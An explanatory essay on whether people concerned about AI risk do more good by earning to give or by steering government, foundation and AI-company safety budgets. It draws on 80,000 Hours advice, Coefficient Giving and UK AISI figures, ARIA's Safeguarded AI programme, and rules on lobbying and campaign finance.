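# Influencing government and AI company safety budgets compared with donating personally

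## The choice between giving money and influencing larger budgets

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job in order to donate much of the extra income. Steering a budget means changing how much an institution spends, or what it spends money on, by working inside it or putting pressure on it from outside. People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI can do either, and since the mid-2010s they have argued about which does more good. AI safety, the field they want to fund, includes research on making AI systems behave as intended, tests of what those systems can do, protection against misuse, and training for people who do this work.

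The argument for influencing budgets is that governments and large companies spend far more than any employee earns, so a person who shifts even a small part of such a budget towards useful safety work will usually achieve more than they could by donating. The Center for Global Development's *Effective Altruists Should Be Working Here* makes a general version of this argument to effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. It argues that governments spend about $23 trillion in a normal year, and that someone who is not already rich is more likely to direct some of that than to make a fortune to give away. Its main example is Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The Gates Foundation gave Gavi about $4 billion between 2000 and 2020, and donor governments added $16.5 billion. This example doesn't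 clearly favour influencing budgets over donating, because it began with a gift, though one of a size that few people will ever make. The Center for Global Development also concedes that the effect of any single official or campaigner is extremely hard to measure.

### Earning to give

*Earning to give*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, is the standard description of the practice. 80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that advises people on careers with a social purpose. Under the guide's definition, the job must be morally neutral or better, and donations are typically 20 to 50 per cent of salary. The money should go to funding-constrained organisations, meaning those that could do much more good with more money.

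The guide's example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who earned $250,000 a year and gave away $125,000. The guide compares him with the head of a non-profit earning $65,000, a typical salary in a 2012 survey. Kaufman's donations would have paid almost two such salaries and still left him with nearly twice what either director earned. He and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million over 13 years. Then in 2022 he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a way to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. The couple still give a significant share of their income, but much less in total, and they now expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

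80,000 Hours does not think earning to give is usually the best route, but uses it as a baseline for judging other careers. The method is to estimate how much the best-paid acceptable job would let you donate and how much good that money would do, then see whether another career would do more. Where possible, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the charity, for example, whether it would rather have $30,000 a year from you or have you on its staff. A finance ministry cannot answer that question because nobody offers it donations instead of working there, so comparisons between donating and a government job rest on estimates.

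### How the advice changed

In its first years 80,000 Hours emphasised earning to give, which was simple, memorable and attractive to journalists. By July 2015 it regretted the emphasis. 80,000 Hours (2015) published a straw poll of four of its staff, who thought that between 10 and 20 per cent of altruistic graduates open to any career should earn to give in the long term, and that most of the others should go into policy, research, entrepreneurship or direct work for useful organisations. One reason was that very large donors had appeared. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of a multi-billion-dollar fortune over 30 to 40 years, and would need capable people to spend it well.

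In November 2015, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours set out the full argument in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Todd called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a particular talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research, and the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy had added only about $1 million, which it estimated was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd wrote that other rich donors were willing to pay but doubted that there were enough researchers to hire. He also gave an early version of the case for influencing larger budgets, arguing that civil servants often oversee tens of millions of dollars a year, so slightly more able and motivated ones could do a lot of good.

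Not everyone accepted the change. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford answered the July poll with a share of 50 per cent, perhaps as high as 80. Todd replied that this reasoning relied on the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that evaluators had chosen because it could absorb a great deal of money with few staff. Todd sounded more confident than the survey evidence of the time justified. According to *Should you switch away from earning to give*, a follow-up to the July poll, organisations in the movement reported that they were on average only slightly shorter of people than of money. The same post warned against depending on one or a few donors. That warning looked more justified after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and billions of dollars of its customers' money went missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said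 he was earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had held him up as an example.

By 2018 the phrase "talent gap" had caused enough confusion that 80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which explained that problems usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. That year's *EA doesn't have a talent gap* objected that the balance differs between causes, so people concerned about poverty and people concerned about animals should draw different conclusions. Both points narrow the original advice a good deal. For example, an engineer who would make a poor official has no reason to stop donating just because experienced policy staff are scarce.

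80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* still recommends government jobs, partly because carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one, and because openings for reform appear and close quickly, which favours people already inside. It also warns of long hours, low job security, a slow and politically constrained path to influence, and the risk of making things worse. *Why more EAs should work in government* complains that the wider effective altruism community does not treat government service as a core option, even though 80,000 Hours recommends it for AI governance.

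### The sums available in 2026

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly Moskovitz's and Tuna's money. It is also the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours, which is relevant when weighing that group's advice. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude biosecurity.

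Manifund, a small grant platform, maintains the fullest list of the other philanthropic funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its figures for 2026 add up to roughly $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The figures are partly estimates, and the total counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, is harder to classify. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported a pledge of $1 billion in March 2026, but that sum covers medical research, the economic effects of AI and support for civil society as well as AI safety. Manifund estimates the AI safety portion at about $250 million in 2026. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising safety-related grants, but it had not published a list of them by the start of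 November.

Public bodies that work only on AI safety are smaller. The best-funded example with published plans is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and funds safety research. Its parent department gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the finance ministry announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or about $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). These figures exclude AISI's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The United States has a similar testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

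| Source of money | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| One high earner (Kaufman at Google) | $125,000 a year | Whatever the donor chooses |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in commitments expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million expected in 2026, by Manifund's estimate | Safety of AI models, biological and cyber defence, effects on young people |
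| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $200 million, its target for 2026 | AI safety grants, mostly with clients' money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $64 million in 2026 | Mostly threats to human survival from AI |
| AISI | £60 million (about $80 million) planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120 million | Testing, research and grants |
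| AI companies' own safety teams | No published total | Each company draws its own line |

No leading AI company publishes what it spends each year on its own safety staff and the computing power they use. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The industry does announce support for outsiders. Manifund lists $250 million worth of computing power over five years from the chip maker NVIDIA for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It also lists $5 million from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, and a joint fund of the leading AI companies that started at just over $10 million in 2023 and now appears to be winding down. HM Treasury reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits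 for using their models, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

Kaufman's yearly donation is about one eight-thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since Coefficient Giving's commitments include grants that it will pay out over two or three years. But the gap may widen. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, which donors would spend over many years.

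The table also shows that the largest published AI safety budget is private, which complicates the claim about governments. Even if AISI received all of its additional £120 million in a single year, on top of the planned £60 million, it would have less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. A person who wants to steer a large safety budget might therefore do better as a grantmaker, someone who finds, assesses and recommends grants for a foundation or fund. Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Governments do, however, have far more money that could go to safety but currently does not. DSIT plans to spend £58.5 billion on research and development over the four years to 2029/30, and AISI's planned £240 million is 0.4 per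 cent of that.

### Three ways to influence a budget

A person can argue successfully for a larger safety budget, as someone did for AISI's extra £120 million. The gain is the good the new money does minus the good it would have done elsewhere. It might otherwise have done almost no good, or it might have funded another useful programme.

A person can also change what a budget buys without changing its total. DSIT's plans allow it to move money from programmes that underspend or underperform to more promising ones. The gain is only the difference in value between the old use and the new one, so moving £1 million from a weak testing project to a better one is worth less than £1 million of new testing.

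Improving how well an institution spends its money is the least visible of the three, and probably the most common in practice. An official might pick better contractors, or ask whether a programme is the best way to get the result ministers want. If such work made AISI's planned £60 million go 1 per cent further, it would be worth £600,000 a year (about $800,000), more than six times what Kaufman gave. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and an official would struggle to prove such a gain afterwards.

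Outsiders mostly try to enlarge or redirect budgets, because they rarely see enough of an institution's daily work to improve it. *A flaw in the influence policymakers to make an impact* argues that people with strong analytical and persuasive skills should expect to achieve far more as civil servants than as campaigners, even if they start in an unrelated area. It gives reasons for this but no measurements.

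### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement concerns how much institutional money one person can redirect. Leverage is the value of that money divided by what the person gives up to redirect it. An engineer who gives up $125,000 a year in donations to take a government job, and redirects $1 million a year in that job, has a leverage of eight. If each redirected dollar does half as much good as a donated one, the job does four times as much good as the donations would have.

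The $1 million can only come from the part of a budget not already fixed by law, politics or earlier commitments. *How high impact are UK policy career paths* assumes that 99 per cent of British government spending cannot be influenced, which leaves £8.5 billion on 2018/19 figures. If the true figure were 99.9 per cent, only £850 million would remain. The estimate also has to allow for what would have happened otherwise. If the next candidate would have made the same decisions, the engineer has not redirected any money.

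The growth in funding has reopened the question of whether money or people are scarcer. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. If that holds across the field, another $125,000 adds little compared with another good grantmaker. It may not hold for organisations that large funders overlook or choose not to support, where a private donation could matter a great deal.

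The last dispute is over whether money secured for safety will continue to be spent on it. The flexibility that lets DSIT move money to AISI would also let it move money away. Displacement, in which outside money or work replaces spending that an institution would have made anyway, is a risk for both donors and officials. A foundation's grant to a public laboratory adds nothing if the ministry cuts the laboratory's budget by the same amount, and an official who secures £1 million for one safety team has gained little if the ministry takes it from another safety team.

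## The case for influencing large budgets

The usual argument for government jobs begins by dividing a government's budget by the number of people who run it. 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, an older profile of the British civil service, does this with a budget of £802 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* does the same for the United States, counting only the roughly $1.7 trillion of federal spending that Congress sets each year. The last column below shows how much it would be worth to use each person's share 1 per cent better.

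| Group | Number of people | Budget per person per year | 1 per cent of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: all civil servants | 419,400 | £2 million | £20,000 |
| UK: graduate-scheme level or above | 145,320 | £6 million | £60,000 |
| UK: senior civil service | 5,100 | £157 million | £1.57 million |
| US: all federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| US: federal employees in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $46,000 |
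| US: senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $1.42 million |
| US: political appointees only | 4,000 | $425 million | $4.25 million |

In 2014, the same method gave a figure of more than $6.5 million per employee for the department that then ran Britain's overseas aid. The department already paid for vaccinations and malaria nets, so asking for more of either would have been an ordinary request for an employee to make. But employees could only nudge the department's own programmes, so they had less choice than a donor, who could give to any charity in the world.

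These averages exaggerate what most officials control. The British figures include pensions and other payments fixed by law, and they leave out the nurses and teachers who also decide how public money is spent. The American figures count the same dollar several times, once for the political appointee and again for each official below. 80,000 Hours therefore treats them as an upper bound in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), and guesses that they greatly overstate the influence of junior staff and understate that of senior staff.

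Officials also have discretion, because ministers have too little time to manage everything and often set a vague goal and leave the details to them. In 1997 Tony Blair made Alan Milburn a health minister and told him that the government had no health policy. According to Graham Winyard, then Deputy Chief Medical Officer, the idea for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which helps the health service decide which treatments are worth their cost, came from a meeting he had with Milburn. A Treasury official whom 80,000 Hours interviewed, and later described as junior, determined how £250 million was spent in her policy area. She did this by persuading senior colleagues while ministers were scrutinising only larger sums.

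Such stories show that officials can have this much influence, but not how often they do, or how much better the new use of the money was than the old one. 80,000 Hours heard similar accounts from American officials, some of whom said they had moved billions of dollars, but it did not check them. Those officials also said they had more often done good by stopping a harmful policy than by making something remarkable happen. A calculation based on budgets leaves out most of the benefit of stopping harmful policies. For example, Frances Kelsey controlled almost no budget when she insisted on more tests of thalidomide, a month after joining the US drug regulator. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States.

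80,000 Hours guessed, based on its interviews and reading, that a talented civil servant could improve how well budgets are spent by 1 to 10 per cent, which might be worth hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in an important area. It concluded that a civil service career is likely to do more good than earning to give for someone who has a good chance of getting an influential post, can work on an important problem, and has some clear advantage over a typical official.

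80,000 Hours also argues that a person should be able to influence more dollars in government than they could earn and donate, because they would face less competition. Nearly everyone would like more money, so well-paid jobs attract many able candidates, but fewer people want influence over a government budget enough to accept lower pay. The argument is plausible for a mid-level budget post, but less so for the White House, where many people want influence for its own sake.

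### How much of the budget one official can move

A British civil servant estimated much smaller sums in an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum. If 99 per cent of the £850 billion budget is fixed, £8.5 billion can be moved, which is £340,000 for each of about 25,000 policy professionals. Only roughly 200 Treasury officials oversee spending, and the civil servant put their movable share at £34 million each, or 1 per cent of £3.4 billion. That share should be £42.5 million, because £850 billion divided by 200 is £4.25 billion.

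Combining this estimate with the guess of 1 to 10 per cent suggests that an average policy professional would add the equivalent of roughly £3,400 to £34,000 a year in government spending. At best, that is about equal to the benchmark in the Forum question, a donation of £30,000 a year to highly effective charities, and it is worse if a government pound does less good than a donated one. The Treasury job would add roughly £340,000 to £3.4 million a year using the official's own figure, and about a quarter more using the corrected one.

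This combination may discount twice for fixed spending, because the guess of 1 to 10 per cent referred to whole budgets and may already allow for it. An official can also improve spending that the law requires, for example by running a pension scheme more cheaply. But if 99 per cent of a budget is beyond anyone's influence, the original guess looks too high. Raising the value of the whole budget by 10 per cent would then require making the other 1 per cent eleven times as valuable.

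The same civil servant guessed that about 1 per cent of officials in policy-relevant jobs do more good than the £30,000 donation, and perhaps 10 per cent of those in the effective altruism movement. If so, nine out of ten people in the movement would do more good by donating, provided they could earn enough to give that much. Government work might still do more good on average. If one in ten reached a post worth £340,000 a year and the other nine achieved nothing, the average would be £34,000. 80,000 Hours similarly expects the median person in US AI policy to have little effect, but recommends the career because a few could have a very large one.

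Better evidence that individual officials matter comes from public purchasing. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examined 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia and found that the officials and organisations in charge accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items. Buyers who paid less also did better on other measures of spending quality. This makes a gain of a few per cent from a good official more plausible. The 39 per cent is a share of the variation in prices, not the amount a good buyer saves, and some of it is due to organisations rather than individuals. It is also unclear how far a result about standard goods applies to AI research, which has no market price for comparison.

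### Who would otherwise have had the job

Donors have less reason than officials to worry about what the next candidate for their job would have done. As Jeff Kaufman argued in *Replaceability*, whoever would otherwise have had a donor's well-paid job would not have donated very much. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* likewise treats replaceability as a concern mainly for charity staff and for civil servants working on something uncontroversially good, such as public health, where the next candidate probably has similar values and skills.

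A government AI safety body probably attracts applicants who already care about the subject, so any one of them may change little by getting the job. A finance ministry post that covers science spending sounds less relevant, but it probably attracts few such applicants, so the choice of who fills it could matter more.

*Replaceability with differing priorities* describes the simplest way to make the comparison, which it calls naive. You take your effect in the job and subtract the effect of the person who would otherwise have held it, then do the same for the job in which you would earn to give. This method omits, for example, what the displaced people do next. If the runner-up for a government testing job goes on to do good safety research elsewhere, the person who beat them has added more than the subtraction shows.

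The civil servant on the Forum thought that some junior officials were two to five times as effective as others, but that ability varied less in more senior and powerful posts. If that is right, officials may differ least in ability in the posts that control the most money. The civil servant expected people from effective altruism to make more of a difference through their priorities than through their ability, for example by pressing for more attention to unlikely but very harmful disasters.

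### A test for comparing a job with a donation

All these considerations fit into one inequality. Steering a budget does more good than donating if

B × m × p × v > D

- B is the yearly budget that the job touches.
- m is the movable share of that budget.
- p is the fraction of the movable money whose use this person changes, compared with whoever else would hold the job.
- v is the extra good done by a changed pound, relative to a donated pound.
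- D is the yearly donation that the person gives up.

Suppose an official works on a budget of £40 million, of which 10 per cent can be redirected (all the numbers here are invented). If she redirects 5 per cent of that £4 million, or £200,000, and each redirected pound does a quarter as much good as a donated one, her work does as much good as donating £50,000 a year. That is more than the £30,000 she would otherwise have given. If she redirects only 2 per cent, her work is equivalent to donating £20,000, and donating the £30,000 would have done more good. The two options are equal at 3 per cent, and few officials could tell from experience whether their own figure was closer to 2 or 5.

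In the first case, the official's leverage is £200,000 divided by £30,000, or about 6.7. Multiplying by v gives about 1.7, which favours the job because it is above 1.

The threshold in this test depends heavily on the civil servant's post. For an average policy professional with £340,000 of movable money, p times v must exceed 8.8 per cent to beat a donation of £30,000. For a Treasury spending official with £42.5 million, it must exceed only 0.07 per cent. For someone who could donate as much as Kaufman did at Google, about £93,000 a year at current exchange rates, the thresholds rise to 27 per cent in the average job and 0.22 per cent in the Treasury.

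The inequality covers a single year, but careers in government start slowly. 80,000 Hours estimated that a British graduate entrant needs about 15 years to reach the bottom of the senior civil service. If the official in the example has no influence for 15 years and then achieves £50,000 a year for another 15, her total is £750,000, compared with £900,000 from donating £30,000 a year over the same 30 years. The delay is a greater disadvantage if the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years.

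### Government jobs that affect AI spending

For Americans, 80,000 Hours currently highlights two places with direct power over budgets. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, oversees the budgets and regulations of federal agencies. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees control funding for AI research and for those agencies, and 80,000 Hours thinks they matter more for AI policy than people often realise.

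According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours, the president proposes a budget of roughly $6 trillion and Congress decides the final numbers. Most of the money goes to programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, but the flexible remainder is still very large. In 2024 federal departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military systems, $1 billion on supercomputing for AI and $69 million on national AI research institutes. One per cent of the military sum would have paid for all the institutes, though no single official could have moved the money. The guide also says that bills rarely pass on their own and usually have to be attached to one that Congress must pass, such as the annual budget. This gives an advantage to committee staff who work on the budget.

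80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step to influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or who bring a lot of relevant experience from outside. Congress is faster, and 80,000 Hours says a good intern there can reach an influential policy job in two or three years. This path requires few formal qualifications but often more than 60 hours of work a week. For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships, congressional jobs and short master's degrees rather than long ones.

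Political donations can interfere with this plan. Many of these jobs are partisan, and 80,000 Hours warns that people who have associated themselves with one party, including by donating to it, can effectively work only for that party in many roles. Someone undecided between political donations and a political job may therefore want to decide about the job first.

Officials can also do harm, in which case v is negative and a bigger budget increases the harm. For example, 80,000 Hours says they could make AI safety look like the cause of one political camp, falsely suggest that someone has the risks under control, or suppress technology that would have been extremely beneficial. Governments correct mistakes slowly, whereas a donor who backs a poor project can usually stop funding it.

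Even a well-judged proposal needs political approval. In *Ideological tensions between effective altruism and the UK*, a British civil servant who works on AI and the law argues that officials have more influence than outside advisers because ministers commonly accept their recommendations. But because only ministers are elected, they are entitled to overrule the evidence, and they often change priorities. The civil servant has seen colleagues try to block policies they disliked, and thinks this breaks the civil service's code. An official who cares about AI safety can argue for spending more on it, but has to comply if the minister says no.

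The test is harder to apply to AI companies because outsiders do not know B. But when 80,000 Hours revised its article in 2023, it recommended choosing a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because the companies had fewer senior staff, so each probably had more influence over how AI developed. This is the per-official argument applied to influence over the technology instead of money.

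### One director and £59 million

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, gives individual researchers unusual control over money. It appoints programme directors, typically for three years with a possible two-year extension, to define a goal and choose whom to fund. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the time limit pushes directors to cut projects that are not working and spend more on promising ones.

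One of these directors was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and had spent years developing mathematical approaches to AI safety. He launched ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks whether the AI's actions meet a safety specification.

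In the autumn of 2025, ARIA was about to close applications for a team that would train specialised AI models for the programme. Dalrymple had come to think that ARIA would probably select nobody, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recounts that when he mentioned his doubts to two colleagues, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to software tools for proving that other software is correct.

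Few government budgets have a movable share nearly this large. The effect of one person is less clear. The technology officer suggested stopping, and if Dalrymple was right about the applicants, much of the money would have gone unspent anyway. Dalrymple probably made more difference at the start, since another director would most likely have used the £59 million for something else. If he had instead donated as much as Kaufman for three years, he would have given about £280,000. To match those donations, the programme had to do only about 0.5 per cent as much good per pound, beyond the good ARIA would have done by funding something else.

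Whether it passes even that low bar depends on what the programme now achieves, and its purpose has changed. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". Dalrymple handed over to his colleague Nora Ammann in spring 2026 and became an adviser. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for uses in physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

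Someone who had hoped to see gatekeepers adopted for powerful AI would value the new programme less than the old one, though a person worried mainly about hacking might value it more. The programme is due to end in 2027, and ARIA planned to open applications in August 2026 for directors who would start in May 2027. The director jobs are for people who already have an unusual research plan and the expertise to carry it out, so they offer little to an engineer choosing between a large salary and a junior government post.

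## The case for personal donations when large funders have money to spare

The best evidence against donating to AI safety in 2026 is that the field's largest funder has more money than its staff can give away. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move at least $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient Giving had already closed one of its open calls for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it.

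Thirty million dollars is 240 times what Jeff Kaufman gave each year while he was at Google. But money left in the account can still be spent later, so the grantmaker's contribution is to get it spent a year sooner. If waiting a year would make the money do 10 per cent less good (an invented figure), the grantmaker's work is worth about $3 million in donations, or 24 times Kaufman's annual gift. Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years would use a much higher percentage.

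Few people can get the job. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving had hired some successful grantmakers straight from university, but that it rejects anyone below a high bar and often fills fewer posts than it planned. It extended the May deadline because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that an applicant later posted under the article, over 1,500 people eventually applied. Even if Coefficient Giving hired 30 of them, it would be accepting only about one in 50. Applying takes some time, but an interested high earner can keep donating while they apply and continue if rejected.

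### Why good organisations still lack money

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser by listing five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, including METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. The Fund's temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars, mostly using common sense. Alexander argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and if it doesn't, the Fund should stop. Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five organisations, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander wanted.

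Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly can still be short of money. Some of them are stronger reasons to donate privately than others.

| Why the group is short of money | What a private donation adds |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer | Independence, which another grant from Coefficient Giving cannot provide |
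| Its extra work would be useful, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | Little, unless the donor has good reason to disagree with that judgement |
| It found a use for more money soon after its last grant | The same money, some months sooner |
| It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to assess it | The same money, some months sooner, though Coefficient Giving may then give less |

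Other commenters doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 were full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation had ten people, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to assess. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that much of the work is finding people to start projects that don't exist yet. Aaron Scher, another commenter, agreed that there was more money than strong applicants but wanted evidence that recruiting founders works. Muehlhauser had reported "strong success" without giving figures. The $30 million figure therefore measures how much money a grantmaker moves and is only weak evidence of how much good that money does.

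*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the public evidence from spring 2026, supports part of Muehlhauser's argument. It repeats an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and finds that experienced researchers and senior operations staff are also hard to hire. Junior researchers are not scarce. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

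The review acknowledges that its evidence is weak. The part on grantmakers relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and most of the rest on material from MATS. It found almost no public information about who policy organisations need to hire, although some unpublished data suggested a shortage of experienced political staff and of people with both technical and policy knowledge. Its author had been in the field for four months. Still, the contrast between junior and senior people matters when choosing between donating and working in the field. An engineer competing with 2,000 new fellows may do more good by staying in a well-paid job and donating, while an experienced manager probably has more to offer as an employee.

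### The earlier case for small donors

The argument that individuals can fund what large funders miss predates the current abundance of money. In late 2024, Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), rejected the common belief that a small donation merely saves a large funder the same amount. Levin thought individuals could help when a group needs varied funders, a project cannot wait, the law limits the size of a gift, or the work is in an area large funders have decided not to fund. Several of Levin's senior colleagues disagreed.

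Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, reported that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and several other categories. Todd guessed that many of the groups affected could get only about a quarter of the available money, and estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round. A donor who found the best of them could therefore do more good per dollar than Good Ventures did. Todd also suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", who support new organisations early and pass the promising ones on to larger funders.

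Todd expected others to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and this has partly happened. MATS was on Todd's list of groups that could use more money, and Coefficient Giving granted it nearly $40 million in 2025. The gap in political work has lasted longer.

### Paying for lobbying

American 501(c)(3) charities can offer donors a tax deduction, but they may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit, but their donors get no deduction. The rules keep most private foundations from giving much to 501(c)(4) groups. Coefficient Giving has more freedom but is wary of damaging its reputation. In 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) group, but such grants appear to be rare.

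Eight large technology, AI and social media companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000 in the whole year, according to The Counterfactual, a newsletter that urges donors to pay for political work. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the companies also lobby about matters such as tax and competition, and the CAIS Action Fund is only one of several groups on the other side. Anthropic alone gave $20 million to another, Public First. But even ten organisations the size of the CAIS Action Fund would have spent far less than the companies.

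The tax deduction gives donors a reason to prefer research to lobbying. If an American with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) charity, a rule that took effect in 2026 excludes the first 0.5 per cent of income, or $25,000, from the deduction. Deducting the other $975,000 saves the donor 35 per cent of it, or $341,250, in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give only $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group, because that gift would not be deductible. Lobbying would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as research to be the better choice. State taxes may raise this threshold, and capital gains tax changes the calculation for donated shares. People who give less than 0.5 per cent of their income get no deduction for either kind of gift.

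Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, objects that the important difference is between research and advocacy, whatever a group's tax status. Advocacy groups with 501(c)(3) status, such as PauseAI US and Palisade, also lack money, because most large funders avoid campaigns about the risk of human extinction. If Dickens is right, a donor can support advocacy and still claim a tax deduction. Dickens wasn't sure the shortage would last another year.

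Some advocacy groups accept only large donations. In spring 2026 ControlAI, which briefs legislators on the risk of extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Kaufman could have made one such gift a year, but most people who earn to give could not.

### Paying for election campaigns

US law limits a donor to $7,000 per candidate in an election cycle. A billionaire can give a campaign no more than an engineer can, so the number of donors matters a lot. With $125,000, Kaufman could have given the maximum to 17 candidates. Very rich donors can still spend unlimited amounts through super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates but cannot give them money.

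More spending doesn't reliably win elections. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where supporters of AI safety spent $19 million on behalf of Alex Bores. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, spent heavily to defeat him. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. According to Leicht, fights like this have made other politicians less willing to talk about AI at all. He recommends supporting many groups with different politics, because opponents can easily attack a small cluster of similar ones. A conservative donor who helps start a group that Republicans trust might therefore achieve more than someone giving the same amount to an existing super PAC.

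Changing public opinion may be just as hard. The Counterfactual calls for donors to spend billions of dollars on films, advertising and movement-building, partly because only 24 per cent of voters in a 2026 Yale poll counted AI as an important issue, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. Its own example is discouraging, because the documentary *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director and excellent reviews but took only $713,480 at American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The newsletter attributes this to the film's distribution and points to *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households through Netflix.

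### Independent money and early money

An organisation that tests or criticises AI companies loses credibility if those companies fund it. METR, for example, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Private donors can support such watchdogs without raising doubts about their independence, provided the donors' own money doesn't come from an AI company. Kaufman's Google salary might have raised a small doubt.

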